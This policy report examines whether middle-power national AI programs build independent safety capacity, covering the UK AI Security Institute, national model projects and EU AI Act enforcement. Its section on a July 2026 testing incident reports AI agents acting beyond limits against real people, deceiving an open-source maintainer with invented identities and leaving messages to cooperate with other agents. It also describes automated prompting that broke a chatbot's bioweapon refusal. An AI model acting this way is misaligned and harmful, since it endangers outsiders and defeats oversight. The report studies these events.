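# Do Middle-Power National AI Programs Build Their Own Safety Research Capacity?

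## National AI models and what independent safety capacity means

A national AI model is a language model that a government funds or otherwise supports so that its country has a system suited to its own languages, laws and public services. Politicians and companies often call the wider effort "sovereign AI". Some of these governments have also set up safety institutes, public bodies that test what advanced AI systems can do and how they fail. The most capable systems come from a few companies in the United States and China, so most other countries rely heavily on AI trained abroad. Such a country needs more than its own model to find the faults in that AI independently and get them fixed.

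*Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez 2024), an early survey of the field, lists the reasons governments give for funding national AI models, which include protecting national languages and culture, independence from foreign suppliers, and economic growth. Safety testing is not among the stated goals. But Chavez suggests that a government with its own model would bring technical expertise and a direct stake to international talks on AI rules. If that is right, building a model also helps a government learn to evaluate one, though the evidence for this is mixed.

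### Which countries count as middle powers

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer, meaning no company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. The jurisdiction must also have enough weight as a market, a regional influence or a regulator to affect how others deploy those models and what their developers must demonstrate. Earlier writing on AI had reserved the term for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues drop wealth as a criterion because keeping it would exclude Kenya and Nigeria, whose draft laws make some of the heaviest demands on developers in the sample.

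The study takes its definition of a frontier model from California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, which sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ computing operations used in training. A country hosts a frontier developer if a company headquartered there had trained such a model by 30 July 2026, according to published third-party estimates. France and Canada are awkward cases. Mistral AI and Cohere train and release general-purpose models, so both countries have engineers experienced in every stage of the work, but the estimates put both companies below the threshold. One much larger training run could take either country out of the category. The headquarters rule presumably explains why the United Kingdom is in the category even though Google DeepMind is based in London, since its parent company is American.

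Others decide what goes into the most capable models, under another country's law, and all twenty middle-power jurisdictions encounter those models only after they are built.

### From raw text to a working model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the research, divides the development of a general-purpose model into stages, which different organisations sometimes carry out. First, developers collect text and clean it, removing duplicates and, if they choose, material that would teach the model something dangerous. In the next stage, pre-training, the model starts as a large network of random numbers, called parameters or weights. A training program feeds it billions or trillions of examples and gradually adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the words that actually come next. For a leading model, this takes weeks or months on tens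 or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing such a system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language and the world, but it mostly continues whatever text it receives and does not consistently answer questions or refuse requests.

Fine-tuning gives it those habits. Developers train the base model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as examples of good answers, or radiological images if the model is to help radiologists. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training program rewards some and penalises others. The reward may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. This stage needs far less computing power than pre-training but much more human labour. Developers alternate between fine-tuning and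 testing until the model meets their specification, so building any model involves some skill in testing.

Safety training uses the same methods for a different purpose. Developers reward harmless answers along with helpful ones, and they train the model on known attacks so that it learns to resist them. They can also try to suppress dangerous knowledge the model has already learned, which is called unlearning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that each of these methods works only up to a point. A model trained too hard for human approval may flatter or deceive its users, attackers still find wordings that get past the refusals, and unlearning often doesn't last. Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the pre-training data. This can produce a model that never learned the material and that resists later attempts to teach it harmful skills by fine-tuning. Filtering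 is imperfect and hard to do at scale, and only developers who control the pre-training can do it.

Evaluation, red-teaming and alignment research are different kinds of work that produce different results. An evaluation is a structured test that measures, for example, how many of a set of tasks a model completes under given conditions. Human uplift tests, a particularly demanding kind of evaluation, measure how much more people can achieve with a model than without it. Red-teamers attack a model to find examples of failure, such as a rephrased request that gets a forbidden answer or a series of innocent-looking steps that adds up to a harmful task. They can prove that a weakness exists but not that none remains. Alignment researchers develop methods for making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, and for checking that they do. These methods then have to be tested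 on a model. A country can evaluate a model it didn't train if it is given access, but much alignment research requires at least a model whose weights the researchers can inspect and change.

Frontier developers use these products in their release decisions. Their published safety frameworks commonly require them to evaluate a model's dangerous abilities before adding any safeguards, and then to analyze the remaining risk, often drawing on red-teaming. In 2025, several companies could not rule out from their test results that new models had crossed a danger threshold, so they applied stronger safeguards as a precaution.

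### What a country practises when it trains, and when it adapts

Few governments train a model from scratch. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe three options in *Buy versus Build an LLM*, drawing on their work on Singapore's and Switzerland's national models. A government that trains from scratch controls every part of the process, including the knowledge and values that go into the model. It can instead adapt an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, by continuing the pre-training on national text, fine-tuning on local instructions, or adding further safety training. The government then fully controls the adapted weights and where they run, but it usually does not know exactly what went into the original, because most models called "open source" come with open weights and an incomplete account of their data and training. The cheapest option is to buy access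 to a commercial model over the internet, without training anything.

| Skill | Training from scratch | Adapting an open-weight model | Buying access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and filtering the training data | All of it | Only the local data added later | None |
| Pre-training | Yes | In part, where the team continues it on local text | No |
| Fine-tuning and safety training | Yes | Yes, on top of the first developer's work | Little or none |
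| Evaluation and red-teaming | Yes, at every stage | Yes, on the finished base and the adapted model | Yes, as far as the seller permits |
| Research on the model's internal workings | Yes, with the training history to hand | Yes, usually without the full training history | No |

Taiwan's government built its model on a small budget by adapting an existing one. According to Chavez, the Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine (TAIDE) began in 2023 as a project of about $7.4 million. Its engineers took the Llama models of the American company Meta and trained them further on Taiwanese government and media text, partly to offer an alternative to Chinese chatbots. A team doing this work gains experience in fine-tuning and can gain it in testing, but it doesn't learn to pre-train a model from random weights. Its model also inherits whatever Llama learned from Meta's data, and the team has to check how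 its fine-tuning affects the safety training already in the base model.

Local knowledge matters for testing too. In 2023 Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, released a trial version of a different model, made to handle traditional Chinese better. When someone asked it about National Day, it answered 1 October, which is China's. The developers blamed unexpected uses and the tendency of models to make things up, while Chavez thinks training data from China probably made such mistakes worse. A foreign laboratory would have had little reason to ask the question, so this is perhaps the clearest argument for writing tests locally, whether the model was trained at home or abroad.

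Building a model does not necessarily make a country good at safety, since a team can spend its whole budget on fluency in Korean or Hindi and leave adversarial testing to others. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) reports tests of ten models in the main languages of six countries. The researchers measured the accuracy of the models' answers on a multilingual dataset, then used prompts to try to get past the models' safeguards. They concluded that the makers of sovereign models had often missed even the most basic safety standards. Ten models is a small sample, and later versions may do better, but the result is evidence against assuming that a team able to train a model can also make it safe.

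### Skill, access and authority

A country's safety work can be independent in skill, access or authority, and it can have any one of these without the others. It has independent skill if its own people can design tests, run them and understand the results. It has independent access if they can reach the models worth testing without needing permission that someone may withdraw. It has independent authority if they, or a regulator who listens to them, can make a developer respond. None of this requires doing everything at home. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) treats AI sovereignty in general as a spectrum of strategies that improve a country's capacity to decide for itself, rather than as literal self-sufficiency. This view also suits safety work, where a borrowed test can be perfectly good if local staff understand it well enough to find its mistakes.

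The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, for instance, has expertise but lacks authority. It tests the abilities and safeguards of frontier systems, but it has no statutory mandate, and companies choose which models to submit. Schwab and colleagues found evaluation bodies in eleven jurisdictions, and only the European Union's can act on what it finds.

Access to a foreign AI model can end overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe how in June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. An institute that depended on those models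 would still have had its staff and tests, but no models to test.

Open-weight models are less exposed to this, because no government can recall a file that people have already downloaded. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, with its weights due to be published by 27 July. A week after the release, the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a joint assessment of the model's cyberattack abilities. Chatham House, the London policy institute, considers relying on foreign open models significantly better for middle powers than relying on foreign proprietary ones, but warns that it may still leave them dependent. For example, the supplier can stop publishing new versions. Open weights also help only with the models that companies decide to open. The leading American developers' closed models scored well above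 Kimi K3 on the same cyber tests, so an evaluator who wants to see the most dangerous abilities first still has to ask for access.

Five questions turn these distinctions into something that one can check country by country.

1. Does the program have its own staff and money? A committee that meets four times a year cannot run a test, and neither can an institute whose experts all have other employers.
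2. Does it have its own tests? Running a foreign benchmark in translation takes some skill. Deciding what to measure, and noticing when the measurement is wrong, takes more.
3. Does it have access to the models that matter? The best case is pre-deployment access, which lets testers work on a model before its developer releases it, when changes are cheapest. It also matters who can end the arrangement.
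4. Does it do alignment research of its own? Testing finds faults, and someone has to work out how to train models that do not have them.
5. Does it have a way to make findings count? The way may be a legal power, a condition in a government purchase, or a developer's habit of fixing what the testers report. A habit is the easiest of these to lose.

The first, second and fourth questions are about skill, the third is about access, and the fifth is about authority. Building a national model mostly affects skill, and only if the people who build the model also test it.

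### What the count of national projects includes

The *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is the fullest public inventory of national AI projects. It includes a project if a government has materially supported it under a documented instrument, it explicitly aims to serve the national interest, and it involves a real investment in computing infrastructure, models or data. Where the budget is public, the government's share must be at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for a model or dataset. The index excludes the United States, China and projects that began before December 2022.

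CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports 184 sovereign AI projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, up from one in January 2023. Forty percent of the countries back just one project, and ten countries account for nearly 40 percent of all projects.

CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the public page of the index, puts infrastructure at 59 percent of the 184 projects, models at 32 percent and data at 9 percent. It counts projects that span two categories in both, yet the shares add up to exactly 100 percent. A footnote also gives the number of model projects as approximately 63, but 32 percent of 184 is 59. Both discrepancies would disappear if CNAS calculated the percentages from the total number of category labels, which would be just under 200. That is a guess, but either way, infrastructure projects outnumber model projects by nearly two to one.

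Of the roughly 63 model projects, 25 identify the base model they started from. Meta's Llama is a base for 14 of them, and Mistral and Google's Gemma tie for second. Projects that use several bases count under each. Alibaba's Qwen, a Chinese family of open-weight models, is now used in projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates.

The supply of open-weight models may be tightening. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) reports that Meta's AI chief called the company's Muse Spark model unsuitable for open release in its current form, after internal reviews of its biological, chemical and other dangerous capabilities. It also reports that Alibaba has signalled a more closed approach. A safety decision at one American company can therefore determine which models ministries abroad can build on.

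The number of models trained from scratch has grown since 2024, but the published figures do not clearly show that their share of all model projects rose during 2026. The index page lists 21 such projects as of June 2026, more than double the number at the end of 2024. That is a third of the 63 model projects, whereas the August commentary puts the share at about 40 percent, a new high. CNAS does not explain the difference, but an earlier breakdown in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* suggests a possible reason. In January 2026 the index held 50 model projects, of which 40 disclosed their approach: 17 trained from scratch, 19 built on an existing base, and 4 did both. If the newer figure of 21 leaves out four mixed projects, adding them gives 25 out of 63, or 40 percent. However, 17 and 4 also make 21, so the figure on the index page may simply be January's. On the published totals, the share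 is somewhere between a third and two fifths, compared with 34 percent in January without the mixed projects and 42 percent with them.

These models are also small. About two-thirds of those trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, and CNAS places all of them far behind the frontier. They may be good enough for public services, but they limit safety work because they may lack the abilities that evaluators of frontier models worry about. A team that studies only its own model can learn how to filter data, how safety training fails and how to write a test in its own language. It needs someone else's model to study whether a model can break into a well-defended network.

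The index has no category for safety work. It records each project's purpose, location, hardware, budget, licence and partners, among other things, but has no field for whether anyone tested the model or what they found. Its rules also exclude pure regulatory frameworks and most research grants, so it would not count a typical safety institute or alignment research fund, however large. A dataset intended for evaluation can still qualify as a data project, and the entry for one South Korean model lists a government agency as its benchmark evaluator.

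The index's omission of safety is not evidence that national programs neglect safety, and nobody can use its totals to work out what share of the money goes to testing. The omission does show that a country can meet every condition for a sovereign AI project without testing anything. If a government has safety capacity, it may be in another institution with its own budget and its own dealings with frontier AI companies.

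## The United Kingdom: a large testing institute that relies on voluntary access

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, after the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It reasoned in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that governments could not make effective rules for AI until they understood it better, so the state needed its own researchers working on the most advanced systems. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and moved its focus towards security risks, including threats to national security, as the trade association techUK noted in *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). Alignment remained one of its research areas.

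The institute tests models built by others. A separate Sovereign AI Unit, which the government set up in November 2025 with up to £500 million, is responsible for building up British AI. Britain acquired its testing skill by hiring people who already had it, rather than as a by-product of training a national model, and it had to bend civil service rules to hire them.

### Money, staff and pay

The AI Security Institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In its annual report for 2025–26, DSIT (2026) allots the institute £240 million over the four financial years from April 2026. That averages £60 million a year, about 0.4 percent of the department's research budget. The institute's own figure is £66 million a year, which may include money from outside the research budget or may be older. The institute also has priority access to public computing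 facilities worth more than £1.5 billion.

DSIT says the institute has over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models. Recruiting those staff was hard because civil service posts normally go to open competition, while AI companies often take a candidate from application to first day in a week. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes a small pilot that let the institute fill some posts without open competition, provided the roles and interviews met agreed conditions. The commission then widened the arrangement and offered it to other public bodies. The law allows such exceptions to let departments bring in rare skills for a fixed period, so the institute may have to keep replacing people it has only just trained.

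The institute also needed a way to pay technical staff more than ordinary civil service salaries. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, a notice for technical jobs open to almost all nationalities, lists salaries from £65,000 to £145,000. Each combines an ordinary civil service salary with a "technical allowance", which at the top level adds £70,395 to a base of £74,605. The employer's pension contribution applies only to the base. The institute's *Chief Research Officer* advertisement, from June 2026, offered £230,000 to £240,000. Its *Director AISI* advertisement offered at most £162,500 for the person who would run the institute alongside that officer. The private sector still pays more.

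Much of the senior expertise comes from the companies whose models the institute tests. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jade Leung led OpenAI's governance team before becoming the institute's chief technology officer. She moved up to vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By November the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) under that title.

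### From an access agreement to a published score

No British law requires developers to show the institute anything, so each evaluation depends on an agreement. DSIT reports that the institute has access agreements with the major frontier developers, as well as a memorandum with Google DeepMind on joint research. The agreements can give the institute early access to a model and let it turn off some of the classifiers, the filters that developers normally include to block dangerous requests. Customers who use the model after release have those filters on and may never see its full capabilities.

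The testers then ask how well the safeguards hold and what the model could do without them. New York Times reporters watched red-teamers test the safeguards and described the work in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), carried by The Star. A chatbot had refused to help with a biological weapon, but it eventually complied after the team used its own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts. The newspaper agreed not to name the system, which was prudent but prevents the public from checking whether the developer fixed the weakness.

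Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but released it only to selected organisations, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. The British institute received access and published its evaluation that same month, while most governments had no access, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026).

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test that the institute used. One is the capture-the-flag task, in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden data. These tasks have four levels of difficulty, ranging from tasks for people without technical expertise to tasks for experts. On the two hardest levels, the testers averaged five runs per model and allowed each run up to 50 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model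 reads and writes. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 percent of the expert tasks. No model could complete any of them before April 2025.

Such tasks test single skills, whereas a real attack takes dozens of steps across many machines. So the institute also built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to solve, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the office-network part, so the failure was poor evidence about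 its ability to attack the equipment.

With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, if the attempts were independent. The scores also depend partly on the token budget, since the model was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. The ranges are easier to attack than real networks because nobody defends them and a model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks once someone had given it a way in. It could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

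A month later the institute tested a newer version, which fully solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to results quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). With samples this small, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck. The Cooling Tower result is harder to dismiss, since one success is enough to show that a model can do something. In November 2025 the institute had estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend as well, as The Decoder reported in *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Two years ago the best models could barely do beginners' tasks, but the tests are now too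 easy. The institute has said that undefended ranges will no longer distinguish the strongest models, and it plans new ones with active monitoring and defenders who respond.

Outsiders can see much less of how the results reach the developer. The AI Security Institute says that its collaborations let it support companies' safety decisions, and in an advertisement for a research chief it credits itself with "concrete safety improvements". Its public account of the Mythos evaluation ends with advice to other organisations about software updates, access controls and logging, but does not cover what Anthropic learned from the tests or changed because of them. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, objects more generally that a company can mention government testing in its own report on a model without disclosing what the testers found, how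 it responded, or whether they thought the response was good enough.

### Inspect, the shared testing software

The institute runs evaluations in Inspect, an open-source software framework that it wrote. An Inspect evaluation has a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to attempt them, and a scoring rule. The procedure can be a single question or a long session in which an agent uses a command line and other tools. Because the parts are separate, a tester can run the same tasks on a new model, or replace the scoring rule, without rewriting the rest of the evaluation.

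Several other national safety institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, some of them in the United States, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). They think it could become the standard tool for public bodies, companies and laboratories if the UK government keeps funding it. Inspect saves smaller countries a good deal of engineering work, and sharing the same software makes joint exercises between institutes easier. It doesn't provide models or the judgement about what to test, but the US government can't withdraw it.

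### Alignment research at the institute and beyond it

Besides testing, the institute researches alignment and control, which means overseeing a system safely even if it is somewhat misaligned. In related work, it studies whether models could copy themselves, do AI research on their own or evade attempts to control them. In 2026 it was also inviting researchers to propose ways of investigating misbehaviour by agents that were still more than a year away.

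Most of the money the institute has announced specifically for alignment goes to outsiders. It leads a fund called the Alignment Project with several partners. The fund, which the UK government launched, initially offered grants of up to £1 million, along with up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon's AWS. Yoshua Bengio and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser sit on its advisory board, and it accepts applicants from fields including computer science and cognitive science. By June 2026 it had awarded over £27 million to more than 60 teams around the world. The average is around £450,000 per team, enough to fund a few researchers for a couple of years.

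The fund gives Britain influence over which alignment problems people work on, but awards to foreign teams build research capacity outside Britain. Cavanaugh and Camilleri go further, warning the institute against "becoming a research funder" because its technical staff are its scarcest asset. This seems too strict. Reading proposals takes time, but alignment has few other public funders, and 60 outside teams can try more ideas than one institute. The results are hard to judge because the awards are recent, and the number of teams and the amount of funding don't show whether any method works.

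### The July 2026 testing incident

In July 2026, the institute's staff were comparing a new cyber range with an existing one by running seven models on them, 122 runs in all. In ten of those runs, agents took unrequested actions against real people and organisations on the internet. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

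In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It used several invented identities to press the maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left reusable accounts and public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. The institute has found no lasting harm, though it admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on someone being alert.

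None of the agents broke out of the isolated machines they ran on. They didn't need to, because the testers had given them internet access to download tools. The testers had also turned off the developers' cyber classifiers to see the models' full ability, and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that the challenge couldn't be solved within its limits. That mistake can't fully explain the behavior, because agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had everything they needed.

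The two OpenAI actions came from a single run, so such actions occurred in one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs, compared with nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about one in five. Later agents were building on what earlier ones had left behind, and the set-up was unusual, so these figures don't measure how often the models misbehave in ordinary use. The institute can't yet tell how far the agents treated the situation as fictional.

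The institute's security team discovered the problem on 28 July, when general monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. But the activity had begun on 25 July, and no one had been watching the evaluation as it ran. The institute concedes that it had accepted open internet access as a reasonable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

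The institute has since begun to restrict what agents on its cyber ranges can reach, to build monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and to check that each task can be solved in the intended way. It is also auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that it may have missed, and it planned an outside review by METR, an American evaluation group. In October, 420 scientists went further and signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), which recommends that anyone testing cyber-capable models start by disconnecting them from the internet. The institute prefers narrower controls because a test without internet access may underestimate what a human attacker could do with the same model. That is a real drawback, but after July, those who want to keep the connection should have to justify it.

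The incident is evidence both for and against the institute's skill. Its testers missed a danger that good containment would have limited, but its security staff then caught the breach and published an account that embarrassed the institute. They also found that a model with alignment training had tried, unprompted, to deceive real people in pursuit of a task, which matters well beyond the institute.

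### Washington and the question of who tests first

The institute could run those tests in July because it still had access to both models. During 2026, that access came to depend less on the companies and more on the American government.

In early June President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily let US agencies test new models for 30 days before release. The Commerce Department directive that led Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed later that month. The White House, citing security, also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The government let Anthropic restore access only after weeks of negotiation.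 There is no public information on whether the British institute lost any access in June, but by 25 July it was testing both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with filters disabled.

In July, American officials reportedly took over choosing early users. Until then, Anthropic had decided who could join Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had decided who could join Daybreak, its own programme for cyber defenders. CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that both companies' lists of participants now needed government approval under a new programme called Gold Eagle. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and called participation voluntary. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* sets out both accounts but gives more weight to the events of June than to the denial.

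In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations, so the institute did not receive it. Then on 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them. A senior official said that these were American companies and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Neither company would comment.

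The evidence that a model missed British testing is strong only for Mythos 5.1, because de Zoete acknowledged it and Anthropic's announcement restricted the model to Americans. The evidence is weaker for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which Anthropic and OpenAI launched on 22 September. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, links them to the request based on Politico's sources, and neither company had answered his questions when he published. The three models were probably released without British testing, but nobody with direct knowledge has said so on the record.

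The reversal is even less well documented. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request. Reuters relayed the story, published in The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), but got no immediate response from President Trump's representatives or the two companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is exactly the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories, the period when the hold was public knowledge. The hold itself probably lasted longer, because Anthropic had already kept back Mythos 5.1 when the Politico story appeared.

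### Skill that others can leave idle

On this evidence, the institute has independent skill, though July's lapse qualifies that judgment. It designed its own ranges, wrote software that other countries' testers use, and measured a jump in cyber ability that few other governments could check. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. Much of this record comes from the institute, its parent department or sympathetic observers, and the companies' responses are mostly not public. But the Mythos results include enough detail about runs, budgets and limits for a sceptic to challenge them.

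Wählisch suspects that dependence on companies also limits what the institute is willing to publish, because a tester who criticises a developer too forcefully may not get the next model. The incident report is some evidence against this. In it, the institute named Anthropic's model as the source of nearly all the harmful actions, and none of the reporting on the September hold links the hold to the report. But this is a single case, and the institute had to explain its own failure anyway. It doesn't always identify the system at fault, since its red team left a chatbot unnamed.

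A different weakness appeared in September, when a third party told both companies to wait and the institute's good relations with them did not protect it. British ministers could legislate for a right of access, as the European Union has done, but such a law would subject a company to conflicting demands from two governments. The institute has not asked for that kind of power. On 12 October, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it wrote that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers and would work with them on shared standards. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes this as a delicate path as demands for regulation grow.

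Without early access, the institute could still test closed models after their public release, with the filters on, and could test open-weight models freely. It recently found that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the institute lost all access to closed models, its knowledge of dangerous cyber abilities might therefore be roughly half a year behind. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025, so this fallback is improving. But the fallback would have been little help in April, when Mythos Preview was not on public sale and British banks and hospitals needed to know what it could do.

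## The European Union, France and Germany: legal power to test

The European Union can compel a developer to open a model to testers, which the British institute cannot do. Its AI Act became law in 2024, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce the Act's rules on the most capable models. None of the other nineteen jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped legally requires developers to evaluate their models. But the Commission has far fewer technical staff than the British institute, and every use of its new powers on record by early December was a request for information.

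### Duties under Article 55

The strictest rules cover what the Act calls general-purpose models with systemic risk. These are models whose reach or abilities could seriously affect public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole across the EU. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. That is a tenth of the Californian threshold for a frontier model, so a company that doesn't count as a frontier developer in California can still come under the strictest European rules.

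Article 55 gives the providers of these models four duties. A provider must evaluate its model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing (the Act's term for red-teaming), and keep a record of the tests. It must assess and reduce systemic risks that may arise from the model's development, release or use. It must report serious incidents and possible remedies to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. It must also protect the model and the computers it runs on from attackers.

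The Act does not specify which tests to use, but a separate Code of Practice fills in much of the detail, and companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must do their own tests and also bring in qualified outside evaluators. They send any outside reports to the AI Office with their own report on the model. The company still organises the testing, and the AI Office starts from what the company sends.

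Researchers disagree about how far these duties reach beyond Europe. In one view that Schwab and colleagues review, a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers fuller paperwork at little cost. In another, the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and companies that sign will follow the Code worldwide because customising a model for each market is expensive. The second view seems closer to the truth for testing, since a model that shows a dangerous ability in a Brussels test has the same ability in California.

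### What the Commission can demand

The AI Office is part of the Commission's department for digital policy. It can request information, request access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to reduce a risk. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The fixed sum therefore sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

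The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows testers to access a model's source code, its weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, and to inspect and change the system's state while they use it. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. Providers must also make sure that no technical constraint seriously impedes the evaluation, which presumably covers the classifiers that British testers have to ask companies to turn off. The Commission can also make a provider disable logging that would record what the testers did. This matters because a developer who can read the testers' prompts could train a model to pass the test without making it any safer.

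The Commission can use these powers before it opens a formal case. If it finds an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage, it can also order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market. A fine takes longer, because the Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply.

These powers depend on the European market. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amended Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the market in the Union, wherever they are based. A developer must tell the Commission once it knows that a model in development will belong to the top class, so the Commission should learn of such models early. It would find it harder to argue that it may test a model that nobody in Europe can buy. The British institute examined Mythos Preview in April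 under a voluntary agreement. Anthropic also offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. It made that offer before the Commission had any power to require access.

The AI Office calls private technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where those discussions fail, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. In daily practice this may look a lot like the British approach, except that a company that stops cooperating with Brussels risks a fine.

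### The people behind the powers

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, but that could mean fewer than 30 people. The British institute has over 100 technical staff, although it has no law to enforce. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a lower figure of 36 for the EU unit, and the two counts may differ in date or definition.

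A second unit handles regulation and compliance. Together the two had 71 employees just before the powers took effect, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises about 40 more contract posts during 2027, but the Commission may postpone or cancel the recruitment if the budget falls short. If it fills every post and nobody leaves, the units will have about 110 people at the end of 2027. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

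The EU AI Office has been slow to hire before. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* described an office of more than 125 people that planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, apparently 2025. That would have brought it to at least 160 people. The later official figure of "more than 140" suggests that the office missed its target or lost people about as fast as it hired them. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October 2026 the Commission was facing criticism within Europe over the pace and resources of enforcement.

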